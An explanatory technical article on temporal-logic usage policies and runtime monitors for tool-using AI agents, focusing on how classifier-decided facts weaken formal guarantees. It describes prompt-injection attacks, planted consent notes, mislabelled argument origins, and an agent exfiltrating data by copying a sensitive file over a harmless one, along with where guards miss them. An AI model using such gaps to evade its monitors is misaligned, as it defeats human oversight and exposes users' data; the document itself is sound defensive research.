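# Using learned classifiers to decide the basic facts in formal policies for AI agents

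## What a formal agent policy is and what its guarantee assumes

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools to do things like read mailboxes, query databases, send messages or move money. It chooses which call to make next. A usage policy limits what the agent may do with those tools. Some limits concern a single call, such as a ban on transfers above a fixed sum, but many others concern the order of events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that a transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. Attackers exploit this with chains of calls that each look harmless alone, which is why more than 90% of attacks succeed in STAC, a collection of recorded attacks on agents.

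A formal policy expresses such a rule as a formula in temporal logic, a branch of logic with operators for words like "always", "until" and "since". A program called a monitor reads the record of the agent's run and reports whether the run violates the formula. Because the formula has exactly one meaning, a mathematician can prove that a monitor computes the right answer. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked such a proof for a monitor called VeriMon.

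Policies of this kind are already in commercial use. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about sequences of tool calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that development teams want, among other rules, one that stops an agent from contacting outside parties after it has accessed confidential data.

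To apply that rule, a person or program has to decide the basic yes-or-no facts that its formula joins with logical operators. Records show whether the agent sent an email, but whether a document contains confidential data depends on what its text means, and in practice a classifier, often another language model, has to decide. Classifiers make mistakes, so anyone who builds or judges such a system has to ask how much a proof about the monitor guarantees when some of the facts it relies on may be wrong.

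### Traces, atoms and labellers

An agent's run is a sequence of steps, in each of which the agent receives an input, such as a user's message or a tool result, and produces an output. An atomic proposition, or atom, is a yes-or-no statement about one step, such as "the agent sends an email at this step". A trace records the set of atoms that hold at each step. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example with two atoms, p and r. In the trace {p}, {p, r}, ∅, only p holds at the first step, both atoms hold at the second and neither holds at the third.

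Policy designers choose what counts as a step, and a careless choice can defeat the policy. InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which an agent issues three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that counts only completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when each is checked. A rule that counts requested transfers denies the third.

The labeller is whatever decides which atoms hold. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define it as a function

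L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^𝒫

where I is the set of possible inputs, O the set of possible outputs and 𝒫 the set of atoms. The function takes the whole history of inputs and outputs up to the present step and returns a set of atoms. It needs the history because a single step often does not settle the matter. The message "yes, go ahead" is a confirmation only in the light of the question before it. The definition places no restriction on how the labeller works. A lookup in the tool log qualifies, and so does a unit test, a trained classifier, a language model or a person.

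### The temporal operators

Five operators are enough for most agent policies. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

- **always φ**: φ holds at the present step and at every later one.
- **eventually φ**: φ holds at the present step or at some later one.
- **φ until ψ**: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that, starting from now.
- **once φ**: φ holds now or held at some earlier step.
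- **φ since ψ**: ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that one, up to and including now.

Textbooks differ on small points. Bollig, for instance, starts from stricter versions of until and since that exclude the present step, and derives the versions above from them.

Authorisation rules mostly refer to the past, because the system has to decide whether to allow a call based on what has already happened. Dogwood has an operator called "formerly within", which is "once" with a time limit, and another called "since within". According to the product documentation, AWS's *Temporal policies*, the limit can be at most 24 hours. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) uses "since" in a rule that lets a banking agent execute a trade of $25,000 or more only if an adviser has approved one and no trade has gone through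 since the approval. Each approval therefore covers one trade. If the rule used "once" instead, a single approval would cover every later trade.

Dogwood and several research monitors also allow formulas to include clock times and data values, so a rule can require that a particular payment was approved within the last hour. The logic with both additions is called metric first-order temporal logic. These additions let policies express more, but they do not change the labeller's role.

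### A worked policy

Consider an office agent under this rule: after reading personal data, send nothing outside unless the user has confirmed since. Three atoms suffice.

- *pd*: the material that the agent reads at this step contains personal data.
- *confirm*: the user confirms at this step that the agent may send.
- *send*: the agent sends something outside the organisation at this step.

The formula is

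always(*send* implies not((not *confirm*) since *pd*))

The inner part, (not *confirm*) since *pd*, is true when the agent has read personal data and no confirmation has come after the reading. The policy is "open" at such a step, and the whole formula requires that the agent never send while the policy is open. By the definition of "since", a confirmation at the same step as the reading does not count, and the agent violates the policy if it reads personal data and sends in the same step.

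The labeller reads *send* and *confirm* from the tool log, which records calls to the email tool with an external address and clicks on a confirmation button. It cannot read *pd* from the log, because a file called "notes.txt" may hold a shopping list or a patient's history, so a classifier has to look at the text.

A monitor for this policy has to store only one bit between steps. The policy is open now if *pd* holds now, or if it was open at the previous step and *confirm* does not hold now. Before the first step it is closed. Here is a run of six steps, with every label correct:

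| Step | Event | Atoms that hold | Open? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens a price list | none | no | undecided |
| 2 | The agent reads a customer's file | *pd* | yes | undecided |
| 3 | The agent looks up an exchange rate | none | yes | undecided |
| 4 | The user confirms | *confirm* | no | undecided |
| 5 | The agent reads a second customer's file | *pd* | yes | undecided |
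| 6 | The agent emails an outside address | *send* | yes | violated |

The user did confirm, but before the agent read the second file. A cruder rule that required only an earlier confirmation would have allowed this run.

### Verdicts and progression

The first five verdicts in the table are "undecided" even though the agent has done nothing wrong. A temporal logic formula is true or false of a complete run, which may never end, but a monitor has only the steps so far. It therefore reports one of three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if no continuation could break it, and "undecided" otherwise.

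The formula "eventually the agent logs out" is satisfied as soon as the agent logs out. A formula that begins with "always" usually has no point at which it is satisfied, because the next step could still break it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the simplest example, "always a", whose monitor has no "satisfied" state. The office agent's policy can't reach "satisfied" either, so the best verdict it can get is "undecided", however long the agent behaves well.

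One way to compute the verdicts is progression, which Alamdari and colleagues use in their monitoring algorithm, TRAC. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. An atom becomes True or False according to its label. If φ′ and ψ′ are φ and ψ as rewritten for this step, then "always φ" becomes "φ′ and (always φ)", and "φ until ψ" becomes "ψ′ or (φ′ and (φ until ψ))". The verdict is "violated" if the result simplifies to False and "satisfied" if it simplifies to True.

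These rules cover operators about the future only, so "since" has to go. The office policy has an equivalent form without it. Let B stand for "no sending before a confirmation", which in full is ((not *send*) until *confirm*) or always(not *send*). The policy is then

P = always(*pd* implies (not *send* and next B))

where "next" refers to the following step. P and the version with "since" agree on every trace.

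Progression handles the six steps as follows. At step 1 no atom holds, and P rewrites to P. At step 2 *pd* holds and *send* does not, so B applies from the next step on, leaving the conjunction of B and P. Step 3 changes nothing. At step 4 *confirm* holds, so B rewrites to True and only P remains. At step 5 B returns. At step 6 *send* holds without *confirm*, so B rewrites to False, which makes the whole conjunction False. B is present exactly when the stored bit in the table is "yes", so the two methods keep the same information in different forms. An advantage of progression is that a person can read the remaining formula and see what the policy still requires of the agent.

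Progression can leave a formula undecided when its verdict is already settled. For example, the formula "always p, and eventually not p" contradicts itself, so every run violates it from the start. But as long as p holds, the rewriting returns the same formula and the monitor reports "undecided". Such formulas are rare in real specifications, and the office policy does not have this problem because its rewriting reaches False at the first forbidden send.

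### Monitoring and enforcement

A monitor that only reports violations would raise its alarm at step 6, after the email had been sent. Enforcement uses the monitor's verdict before the action takes effect. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) explains that computer scientists use "enforcement" to mean preventing violations, whereas lawyers usually mean the penalties that follow them. *VIGIL* (2026) describes the classical enforcement mechanism, a reference monitor, which is a trusted component that the agent cannot bypass and that aborts any event that would break the policy.

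In AWS's product, this component sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS, when a call arrives, the gateway fetches the session history, checks the new request against each policy, and allows or denies it. If the call goes through, the gateway adds it to the history. An operator can first run a policy in LOG_ONLY mode, which only monitors, and later switch it to ENFORCE. Other systems replace a prohibited action instead of refusing it. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks actions while the model is still generating them. If an action violates a policy, Agent-C backtracks and samples a compliant alternative.

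Enforcement requires the classifier to label facts before the actions that depend on them. The gateway can stop the email at step 6 only if the classifier has already labelled the file from step 5. A person who reviews the log a week later can correct the label, but the email will already have been sent.

### The soundness theorem and its premise

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound for any formula of linear temporal logic (the logic of "always" and "until" above) and any finite history of inputs and outputs. TRAC returns "violated" only if no extension of that history can satisfy the formula, and "satisfied" only if no extension can violate it.

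The theorem, however, assumes that the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant atom and no incorrect ones. It guarantees a correct verdict only when the labels are correct. If a label is wrong, the verdict may still be correct, depending on where the error falls, but the theorem can't be used to work out whether it is or how often verdicts will be wrong.

The proof covers only the step from labels to verdict because that is the part that can be proved mathematically, so this limit is not a defect of the proof. The proof does not make the labels assigned to the text any more accurate.

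In an experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, the labels were less reliable than the monitors. MonPoly, an established monitor, flagged 347 of the 483 recorded attack chains in STAC, and VeriMon and a third, independently developed program flagged the same 347. The labels came from keyword patterns on tool names, and checks on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, found two faults: the pattern "ack", meant to catch approvals, also matched unrelated Slack tools, and the patterns labelled some read-only calls as approvals or payments. The researchers repaired the patterns without changing the formulas or the temporal logic. The share of successful attacks that the policies caught then rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs that set off an alarm fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

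Those faults came from matching strings in tool names, one of the simplest labelling tasks. An atom like *pd* requires a judgement about free text, and Kekatos and colleagues exclude policies on the meaning of text from the scope of their method. Commercial policies can nevertheless include them. Dogwood policies can call Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's content-screening service, to judge the meaning of free text, according to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A classifier then supplies the atom's value, so the assumption of a perfect labeller is almost certainly false.

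A formula can also fail to express what the policy's author meant, which is a separate and common fault. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the meaning of the original.

### Misses and false alarms

Alamdari and colleagues report accuracies between 0.77 and 0.99 for language models used as labellers, depending on the model and the environment. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. This measure is too coarse for a policy because it doesn't distinguish between missing personal data that is there and reporting personal data that isn't, which have quite different consequences.

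The usual way to keep the two apart is a confusion matrix, a table that crosses the truth with the labeller's answer. Suppose that an expert has checked 1,000 steps and found personal data in 50 of them, and that the classifier's answers compare as follows:

| | Classifier: *pd* true | Classifier: *pd* false |
|---|---|---|
| *pd* is true (50 steps) | 45 | 5 |
| *pd* is false (950 steps) | 19 | 931 |

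The miss rate is the share of cases with a true atom that the classifier labels false, which is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases with a false atom that the classifier labels true, which is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Each denominator is the total of one row of the table. The chance that a given alarm is mistaken is much higher than the false-alarm rate, at about 30%, because 19 of the classifier's 64 alarms were false.

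This classifier is 97.6% accurate. A program that answered "no personal data" at every step would be 95% accurate on the same steps, but its miss rate would be 100%.

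## Deciding which facts need a classifier

A classifier that decides a basic fact in a policy will sometimes miss cases and raise false alarms. Designers can often avoid these errors because tool logs and databases already record many of the facts that agent policies need, and a small change to the system can record others. It is therefore worth identifying which facts need a classifier before building any.

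### Three kinds of atom

A recorded atom is one that ordinary code can decide from structured data, such as a tool call and its arguments, a database row or a click on a confirmation button. An extracted atom depends on text, but the text determines the answer and only a few answers are possible. For example, a payee's account number may have come from the user's request, a trusted invoice or a stranger's email, and a model that reads all three can pick the right source. A semantic predicate depends on what the text means, and careful readers who have read the whole text may still disagree about it.

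Four questions, taken in order, sort an atom:

1. Does a component that the agent cannot tamper with already store the fact as structured data? If so, the atom is recorded.
2. If not, could the designer make the system store it, for instance by adding a confirmation screen? The atom then becomes a recorded one.
3. If not, can the designer list every possible answer, and would two careful readers of the same text choose the same one? If so, a model can extract the answer.
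4. If not, the atom is a semantic predicate, and the labeller has to judge meaning.

Here are the results for six atoms:

| Atom | Kind | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends something outside the organisation | recorded | the tool's name and the recipient's address |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | recorded | a comparison of the call with the order database |
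| The customer has confirmed | recorded or extracted | a button, or a model's reading of the conversation |
| The recipient's address came from an untrusted email | extracted | a model's comparison of the address with the request and the emails |
| The message contains personal data | semantic predicate | a judgement about the text |
| The request seeks weapons uplift | semantic predicate | a judgement about the request and its likely answer |

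Whether "the customer has confirmed" needs a classifier depends on the system's design. If the customer clicks a button, the click leaves a record. If the agent asks in a chat and the customer replies "fine, as long as it's under $50", a model has to work out whether that covers a $48 exchange with $5 postage. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* uses a compromise in its experiments, giving the agent an extra tool, *action_confirmed*, which only records the user's approval in the trace. The monitor can then read the atom from the log. But the agent calls the tool, so the record proves only that the agent treated the user as having agreed. Anyone deciding which atoms need a classifier should therefore check who writes each record.

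Pattern matching can find card numbers and other personal data in fixed formats, but it can't determine whether "the new hire in the Leeds office" identifies someone. The phrase does so in a small firm but perhaps not in a large one. Weapons uplift means substantial help towards building a weapon. Whether someone asking how to grow a bacterium is seeking such help depends on their aim and on how much the answer would add to what textbooks already contain, and no database records either of these.

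Software can help identify which facts need a classifier. In *VIGIL*, a language model drafts the policy clauses, but it may use only the actions, argument names and values that occur in the recorded run. If a clause needs a fact with no counterpart in the record, the system reports the clause as unsupported. Otherwise, a clause like "never send personal data" would hold on every run, because a condition on an absent fact counts as false in VIGIL's language. Unsupported clauses need a new record or a classifier.

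### A guard that relies on records

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that needs no classifier. Its policies are programs in Lean, a language also used for computer-checked mathematical proofs. When the agent proposes a tool call, the guard intercepts it and derives the facts the policy needs, such as who owns an order, from a snapshot of the application's database. The guard never treats text in tool outputs as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has approved an action has no effect. Consent must come from a trusted confirmation screen. Each confirmation works once, for one action with its exact arguments, and only while the relevant part of the database stays the same.

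A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the guard combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

The last condition makes the guard deny a call when evidence is missing. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if the order has not shipped, but the database has no shipping status for the order. LEANGUARD treats the missing status as an error and denies the call. A naive program would treat "shipped" as false, so "not shipped" would be true and the cancellation would go through.

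Sankar and colleagues prove that whenever the guard allows a call, the call and the history before it satisfy the policy's temporal-logic meaning. The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy forbids, provided the guard's observations accurately reflect the real environment and every consequential call passes through the guard.

The premise of faithful observations serves the same purpose as the perfect labeller in the theorem of Alamdari and colleagues. It is much easier to satisfy, because programmers can test code that looks up an order's owner. Careless code can still violate it, as the keyword patterns of Kekatos and colleagues showed. Some structured fields also contain a hidden judgement. For instance, the retail policy requires an allowed reason for every cancellation. The guard can check that the agent entered an allowed reason, but not that the customer gave it.

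In the first test, five models each attempted 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and possibly more, because the researchers could not check consent when they replayed those runs. With the guard, the agents executed none, which follows from the design because the same rules decide what the guard blocks and what counts as a violation. With ToolSafe, which relies on a trained guard model, 22 runs included an executed violation, compared with 28 without any guard.

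The guard had little effect on how many of these tasks agents completed. They completed 72.7% without it and 70.9% when it explained its denials, a difference that is not statistically significant. When it gave no explanation, they completed 68.9%.

The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the agent directly or through content it reads. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

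Most of that loss came from the way the researchers deployed the guard. They allowed the agents to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to write anything, and gave them no way to obtain a confirmation. Of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved only without the guard, 992 failed after the guard refused to register a patient in the medical application, and 810 failed because the task needed a write that nobody had authorised. Another 103 failed first on missing evidence or on a tool whose effects the guard could not determine. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely need writes, completion stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

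The same deployment makes the attack figures look better, because any attack that needs a write has to fail too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the guard would separate good writes from bad ones if the agents were allowed to write.

In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard admitted no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for passport details under a pretext. For customer-service and travel attacks that work through the reply alone, Sankar and colleagues found that the guard lowered the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%. A policy against such replies needs an atom about what the reply means, which can't be looked up in a database.

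### What the model judge still flags

On τ²-bench, a language model judge also checked the runs for breaches of the benchmark's original English policy, which covers more than the Lean version. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the guard, 5.6% of runs where the guard denied calls without explanation, and 6.5% of runs where the guard explained its denials. The guard had admitted every call in the flagged runs where it was used, so either the formal policy leaves something out, a recorded fact was wrong, or the judge was mistaken.

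All three happened. Across both guarded settings, the judge objected to 182 calls:

| Why the judge objected | Calls |
|---|---|
| It disputed a consent that the guard had on record | 71 |
| It did not see facts that the guard had checked | 37 |
| The agent transferred the customer to a person, for which the Lean policy has no rule | 23 |
| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order, for which the Lean policy has no rule | 23 |
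| It wanted consent for an action for which the Lean policy requires none | 18 |
| Other reasons, including calls that only read data | 10 |

The 37 objections in the second row look like errors by the judge. In 18 runs, for example, the judge objected to activating roaming, although the guard had checked that the phone line was abroad. The objections about transfers point to gaps in the formal policy, but the benchmark's own policy does not regulate the order of requests either.

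The largest group is harder to settle. τ²-bench has no confirmation screen, so a separate model call simulated one, using the proposed action, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. This made "the customer has confirmed" an extracted atom in this experiment, and the 71 disputes are cases in which two models interpreted the same conversation differently. An audit found that the simulated screen was sometimes wrong. For example, it recorded an approval but left out the customer's limit on the payment. The theorem doesn't cover such errors, because it guarantees only that the records contain an unused confirmation.

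The 5.6% therefore does not estimate how often guarded agents break the rules. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the five models tested, and it graded its own runs. The audit covered only runs the judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many violations the judge missed.

### Letting a model choose from a fixed list

Some policies need facts that only text can supply. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, limit the model's part to filling in fields with predefined values. Fixed rules then decide whether to allow the call. ActGov calls each field a record and sorts records into three levels:

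- **Deterministic (L1)**: code computes the value from the system's state. One such record is true if the agent has already made a permitted read of sensitive data.
- **Bounded semantic (L2)**: the value depends on the meaning of text but comes from a finite list, and a model usually picks it. For the origin of an argument, the list includes "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content", "model generated" and "unknown".
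- **Composed (L3)**: code combines other records with "and", "or" and "not".

The first level corresponds to recorded atoms. The second contains extracted atoms and some questions closer to judgement, such as whether a calendar entry's content belongs to the user's task, resembles an injected instruction or is unrelated. A question with few possible answers can still be hard, as with the yes-or-no question "Does this message contain personal data?"

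The published catalogue has 29 types of record in the first two levels, and a model fills in only four of them. But 8 of the 19 policy rules use one of those four or a composed record derived from one. When code combines one of the four with other records, the composed record inherits any error the model made.

Because the model must choose from a fixed list of values, an injected instruction cannot make it invent a new permission. The instruction might still cause the model to choose "explicit user target" where "untrusted injected content" is correct, and that one error can allow a payment.

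In tests on AgentDojo with four models, no attack succeeded against ActGov, whereas between 3.1% and 6.9% succeeded without a defence. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model filled in a record wrongly. The result measures how well the whole system stopped those attacks, but it is weak evidence that the labels were accurate, because a wrong label does not change the result if another rule blocks the call anyway.

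### Using a model only to narrow what is allowed

A semantic predicate is less dangerous if the model's answer can only take permissions away. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its policies this way. For each task, a model writes a policy that lists the permitted sequences of tool calls and the conditions on their arguments. This model is given only the user's request and the tool documentation. If code cannot check a condition, the policy may include a yes-or-no question for a second model to answer.

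If a user asks an agent to "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", the deterministic part of the policy lets the agent read that file and then send one email, to Alice's address. The classifier has to decide whether the draft email is a faithful summary. It receives only the file and the draft, which gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions than the full record of the run would.

If D is the deterministic condition and S is the model's answer, the policy permits the email only when D ∧ S holds. If the model wrongly answers "yes", D still applies, so an attacker who fools the model can change what Alice reads but can't send the email to anyone else. A wrong "no" blocks legitimate work. In one test, the model rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the bank's data listed the rent as a one-time payment.

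Tiffany and colleagues measured security as if an attacker had taken over the agent and every semantic check returned "yes", so their results reflect the deterministic conditions alone. The policies still ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote the policies. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks mostly use the same tools as the task itself, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks. Of the attacks that these conditions missed, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent itself wrote.

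The protection is only as good as D. In the office agent's policy, *pd* also only narrows what is allowed, since a true label can block an email but never permits one. But the policy has no other restriction on sending, so if the classifier misses personal data, the agent may email it to anyone. The designer could add a recorded condition that the agent sends only to addresses in the user's request. The classifier would miss just as often, but a miss could expose the data only to those recipients.

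### Marking the source instead of reading the text

The designer can also replace *pd*, which is true when a file contains personal data, with an atom that is true when the file comes from a source marked as holding personal data. A person decides once for each source whether to mark it, before the agent starts, and colleagues can review that decision. At run time, code only looks up the mark.

The mark has to follow the data, or the agent could escape it by copying the file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for agents that run shell commands. Its system runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, observes which files the command reads and writes, and lets the changes take effect only if the policy allows them. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive list of servers over the report, and then repeats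 the upload command. The system allows the first upload and denies the second, because copying the list marked the report as sensitive. When the agent reads a marked file, the mark passes to everything in its working memory.

On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, with false alarms on 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, blocked 89.2% of the same attacks when given the same policy, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy on traces from the same benchmarks.

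For the office agent, the new atom gives the same verdicts on the six-step run if the customer files are in a marked folder. It does, however, answer a different question from the old one, and the answers can differ in both directions:

- **Harmless material in a marked source.** A page of opening hours in the customer folder now counts as personal data. The agent may not even have used the material. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opened marked files along the way.
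- **Personal data in an unmarked source.** If a user pastes a patient's history into the chat, or a colleague saves it in the wrong folder, the lookup returns "false" and the policy does not apply.
- **Harm without a marked source.** A request for weapons uplift may draw only on what the model already knows, so there is no source to mark. Among runs outside Tether's scope, Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other needed a model to inspect content, for example because the agent had made a malicious change to a file that it was allowed to edit.

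A designer who cannot accept the second loss can combine the two methods, setting *pd* to true if the source is marked or a classifier finds personal data in the text. The classifier can then cause misses only on material from unmarked sources, but its false alarms add to those from the marks. Sistla and colleagues likewise suggest pairing their system with trusted classifiers for attacks that depend on meaning. The resulting guarantee would hold "modulo the classifier's correctness", meaning that it would depend on the classifier's labels being correct.

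## Defining a predicate and measuring the classifier's errors

Each atom that only a classifier can decide needs a definition that people can apply to real text. Without one, nobody can tell whether a label is wrong, so an error rate has no meaning.

### A written definition of "contains personal data"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Two careful readers can accept that definition and still label a company's phone number differently.

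Such differences can matter more than the difference between a good classifier and a bad one. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two public test sets using their own definitions. On one of them, switching from the old labels to the new ones changed the share of true cases their detector found by up to 69 percentage points, although the text and the detector's output were the same. For example, the old labels counted "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number. Hsu and Berlin removed that label because their definition requires some sign in the text that the number belongs to a passport.

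They wrote a definition for each of 12 kinds of identifier, stating what belongs in the category, what evidence the text must contain, which characters to mark and how to treat borderline cases. Under the definition for card numbers, "My credit card number ends in 4327" counts, and so does a number presented as a card number even if its check digit is wrong. An order number that happens to have the format of a card number does not count.

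For *pd* in the office agent's policy, a definition might begin: "The material states something about a private individual, and a recipient outside the organisation could work out who that is." Rulings on borderline cases then do most of the work:

| Text the agent reads | *pd* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Lopez of 14 Elm Road owes $300" | true | The name and address identify her |
| "The new hire in the Leeds office is on sick leave" | true | The labeller cannot check how many people work there, and doubtful cases count as true |
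| "Call our support desk on 0113 496 0000" | false | The number belongs to a firm |
| "The card on file ends in 4327" | false | Four digits alone identify nobody |
| An invented customer in a training manual | false | No real person is involved, if the text makes that clear |

The Leeds ruling is based only on what the labeller can see. If the answer depended on the size of the office, a classifier without a staff list would make errors that no training could remove. Doubtful cases count as true because missing a true case is the unsafe error for this atom.

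A ready-made detector comes with its developer's definition. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model that marks personal data in text, and its model card (OpenAI, 2026) limits the phone category to numbers associated with a private person. Hsu and Berlin's detector also flags firms' numbers, so under the table above it would raise a false alarm on the support desk's number. A designer who adopts either detector has to measure its errors again under the policy's own definition.

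### What the labeller judges and what it sees

The atom *pd* concerns one step, in which the agent may read anything from a two-line message to a 200-page file. The classifier could judge a paragraph, a message, a window of recent messages or the whole conversation, and an error rate measured on one of these does not apply to another. Suppose a classifier reads a file in 50 pieces, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on each, and the step counts as *pd* if the classifier flags any piece. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate for the step is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

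Small units also leave out context. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic English examples, the Privacy Filter found 91.9% of phone numbers when words such as "my home landline number" came just before them, but only 31.8% when the number stood alone. It also did poorly when a user announced that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. A labeller that receives only the latest message is unlikely to recognise that number.

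A designer may restrict the classifier's input to save time or to keep out injected instructions, but the annotators who write the reference labels should still see the whole run. If the evidence that a predicate is true lies outside the classifier's input, annotators who see only that input will probably label the predicate false, as the classifier did, and the test will not count the miss.

### "Seeks weapons uplift"

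This atom is harder to define because the words of a request may not be enough to decide whether the atom is true. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that AI companies can have trouble telling a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates intent, an attempt to cause or obtain harm, from content, harmful material that appears in the conversation. Many classifiers merge the two. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the model refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread may receive harassing content without having sought it. "Seeks weapons uplift" is about intent, so a policy meant to stop dangerous instructions from leaving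 the system needs a second atom about content.

Berlin and Swanda judge both over the full conversation, because a user can work toward a harmful goal through turns that each look harmless. Whether the atom is true at step 9 may therefore depend on steps 1 to 8.

Nobody can observe intent directly, so a workable definition lists signs of it that annotators can check for in a conversation. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models and drew up a list of indicators of worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic used to build a classifier. But if an attacker avoids every listed sign, the predicate defined by the list is false even though the attacker has the intent, and a test based on the list would count the classifier's "false" as correct.

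The definition also needs rulings on what counts as substantial help. University coursework in nuclear engineering, for instance, should normally fall outside it.

### Why nobody can prove the classifier correct

Proving a program correct requires a precise statement of the right output for every input. The monitor has one, because the meaning of the temporal operators determines the verdict for every labelled trace. The classifier has only an English definition, and phrases like "private individual" and "could work out who that is" have no mathematical meaning.

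Replacing the English definition with a formula over characters would change the predicate. The same 16 digits can be a card number in one sentence and an order number in another, so no rule about the digits alone can tell them apart. A rule about the surrounding words would have to anticipate every way of mentioning a card in every language. If someone wrote such a rule, the policy could use it instead of the classifier.

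Image recognition has the same problem. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain that a running system has no ground truth for checking whether it has overlooked a pedestrian. Developers often describe the conditions in which the system should work only implicitly, through the data they collected. Researchers can prove narrower properties of certain classifiers, for example that small changes to an input never change the label, but this doesn't show that the label is correct.

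Engineers therefore assess the classifier's correctness statistically, by estimating its miss rate and false-alarm rate on cases drawn at random from the agent's traffic. Both rates depend on that traffic, the predicate's written definition, and the exact version of the classifier, including its prompt and threshold. They can also change after deployment.

### When annotators disagree

People or models produce the reference labels by applying the definition, and they do not always agree. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators a detailed definition of non-violent crime and 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three annotators did not all agree on 30% of the conversations.

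Many of these disagreements were mistakes. The definition listed piracy, yet three of four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and there were about 100 similar cases. Other disagreements came from gaps in the definition. For example, its section on hate speech did not cover genocide denial. Some cases were ambiguous, including most of those in a manually checked sample of real chats on which three leading language models disagreed. Each model relied on a different provision of the same definition, and a person could choose between their answers only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

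If the definition settles a disputed case, adjudicators should correct the label. If a new ruling would settle it, the author should add one, and the annotators should relabel the cases it affects. If people who know the definition well still disagree, the case has no true label, so calling the classifier's answer an error would be arbitrary.

A report can still account for vague cases by giving each error rate as a range. The classifier in the earlier confusion matrix missed 5 of 50 true cases and raised 19 false alarms on 950 others. Suppose the annotators had also set aside ten vague steps, of which the classifier flagged four. If all ten count as true, the miss rate rises from 10% to 18% (11 of 60). If all ten count as false, the miss rate stays at 10% and the false-alarm rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4%.

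The plain percentage of agreement can make labels look better than they are, because two annotators who nearly always answer "false" will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator gives each answer. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test set for personal-data detectors, labels for data sensitivity agreed 90.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25, so chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement.

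Annotators' mistakes distort the classifier's measured error rates most when the atom is rarely true. Suppose only one of 1,000 steps contains personal data, and an annotator labels it correctly but wrongly marks 0.5% of the others as true. The reference set then has about six "true" labels, five of them wrong, so a perfect classifier would appear to miss five cases out of six. A second person should therefore check every "true" label.

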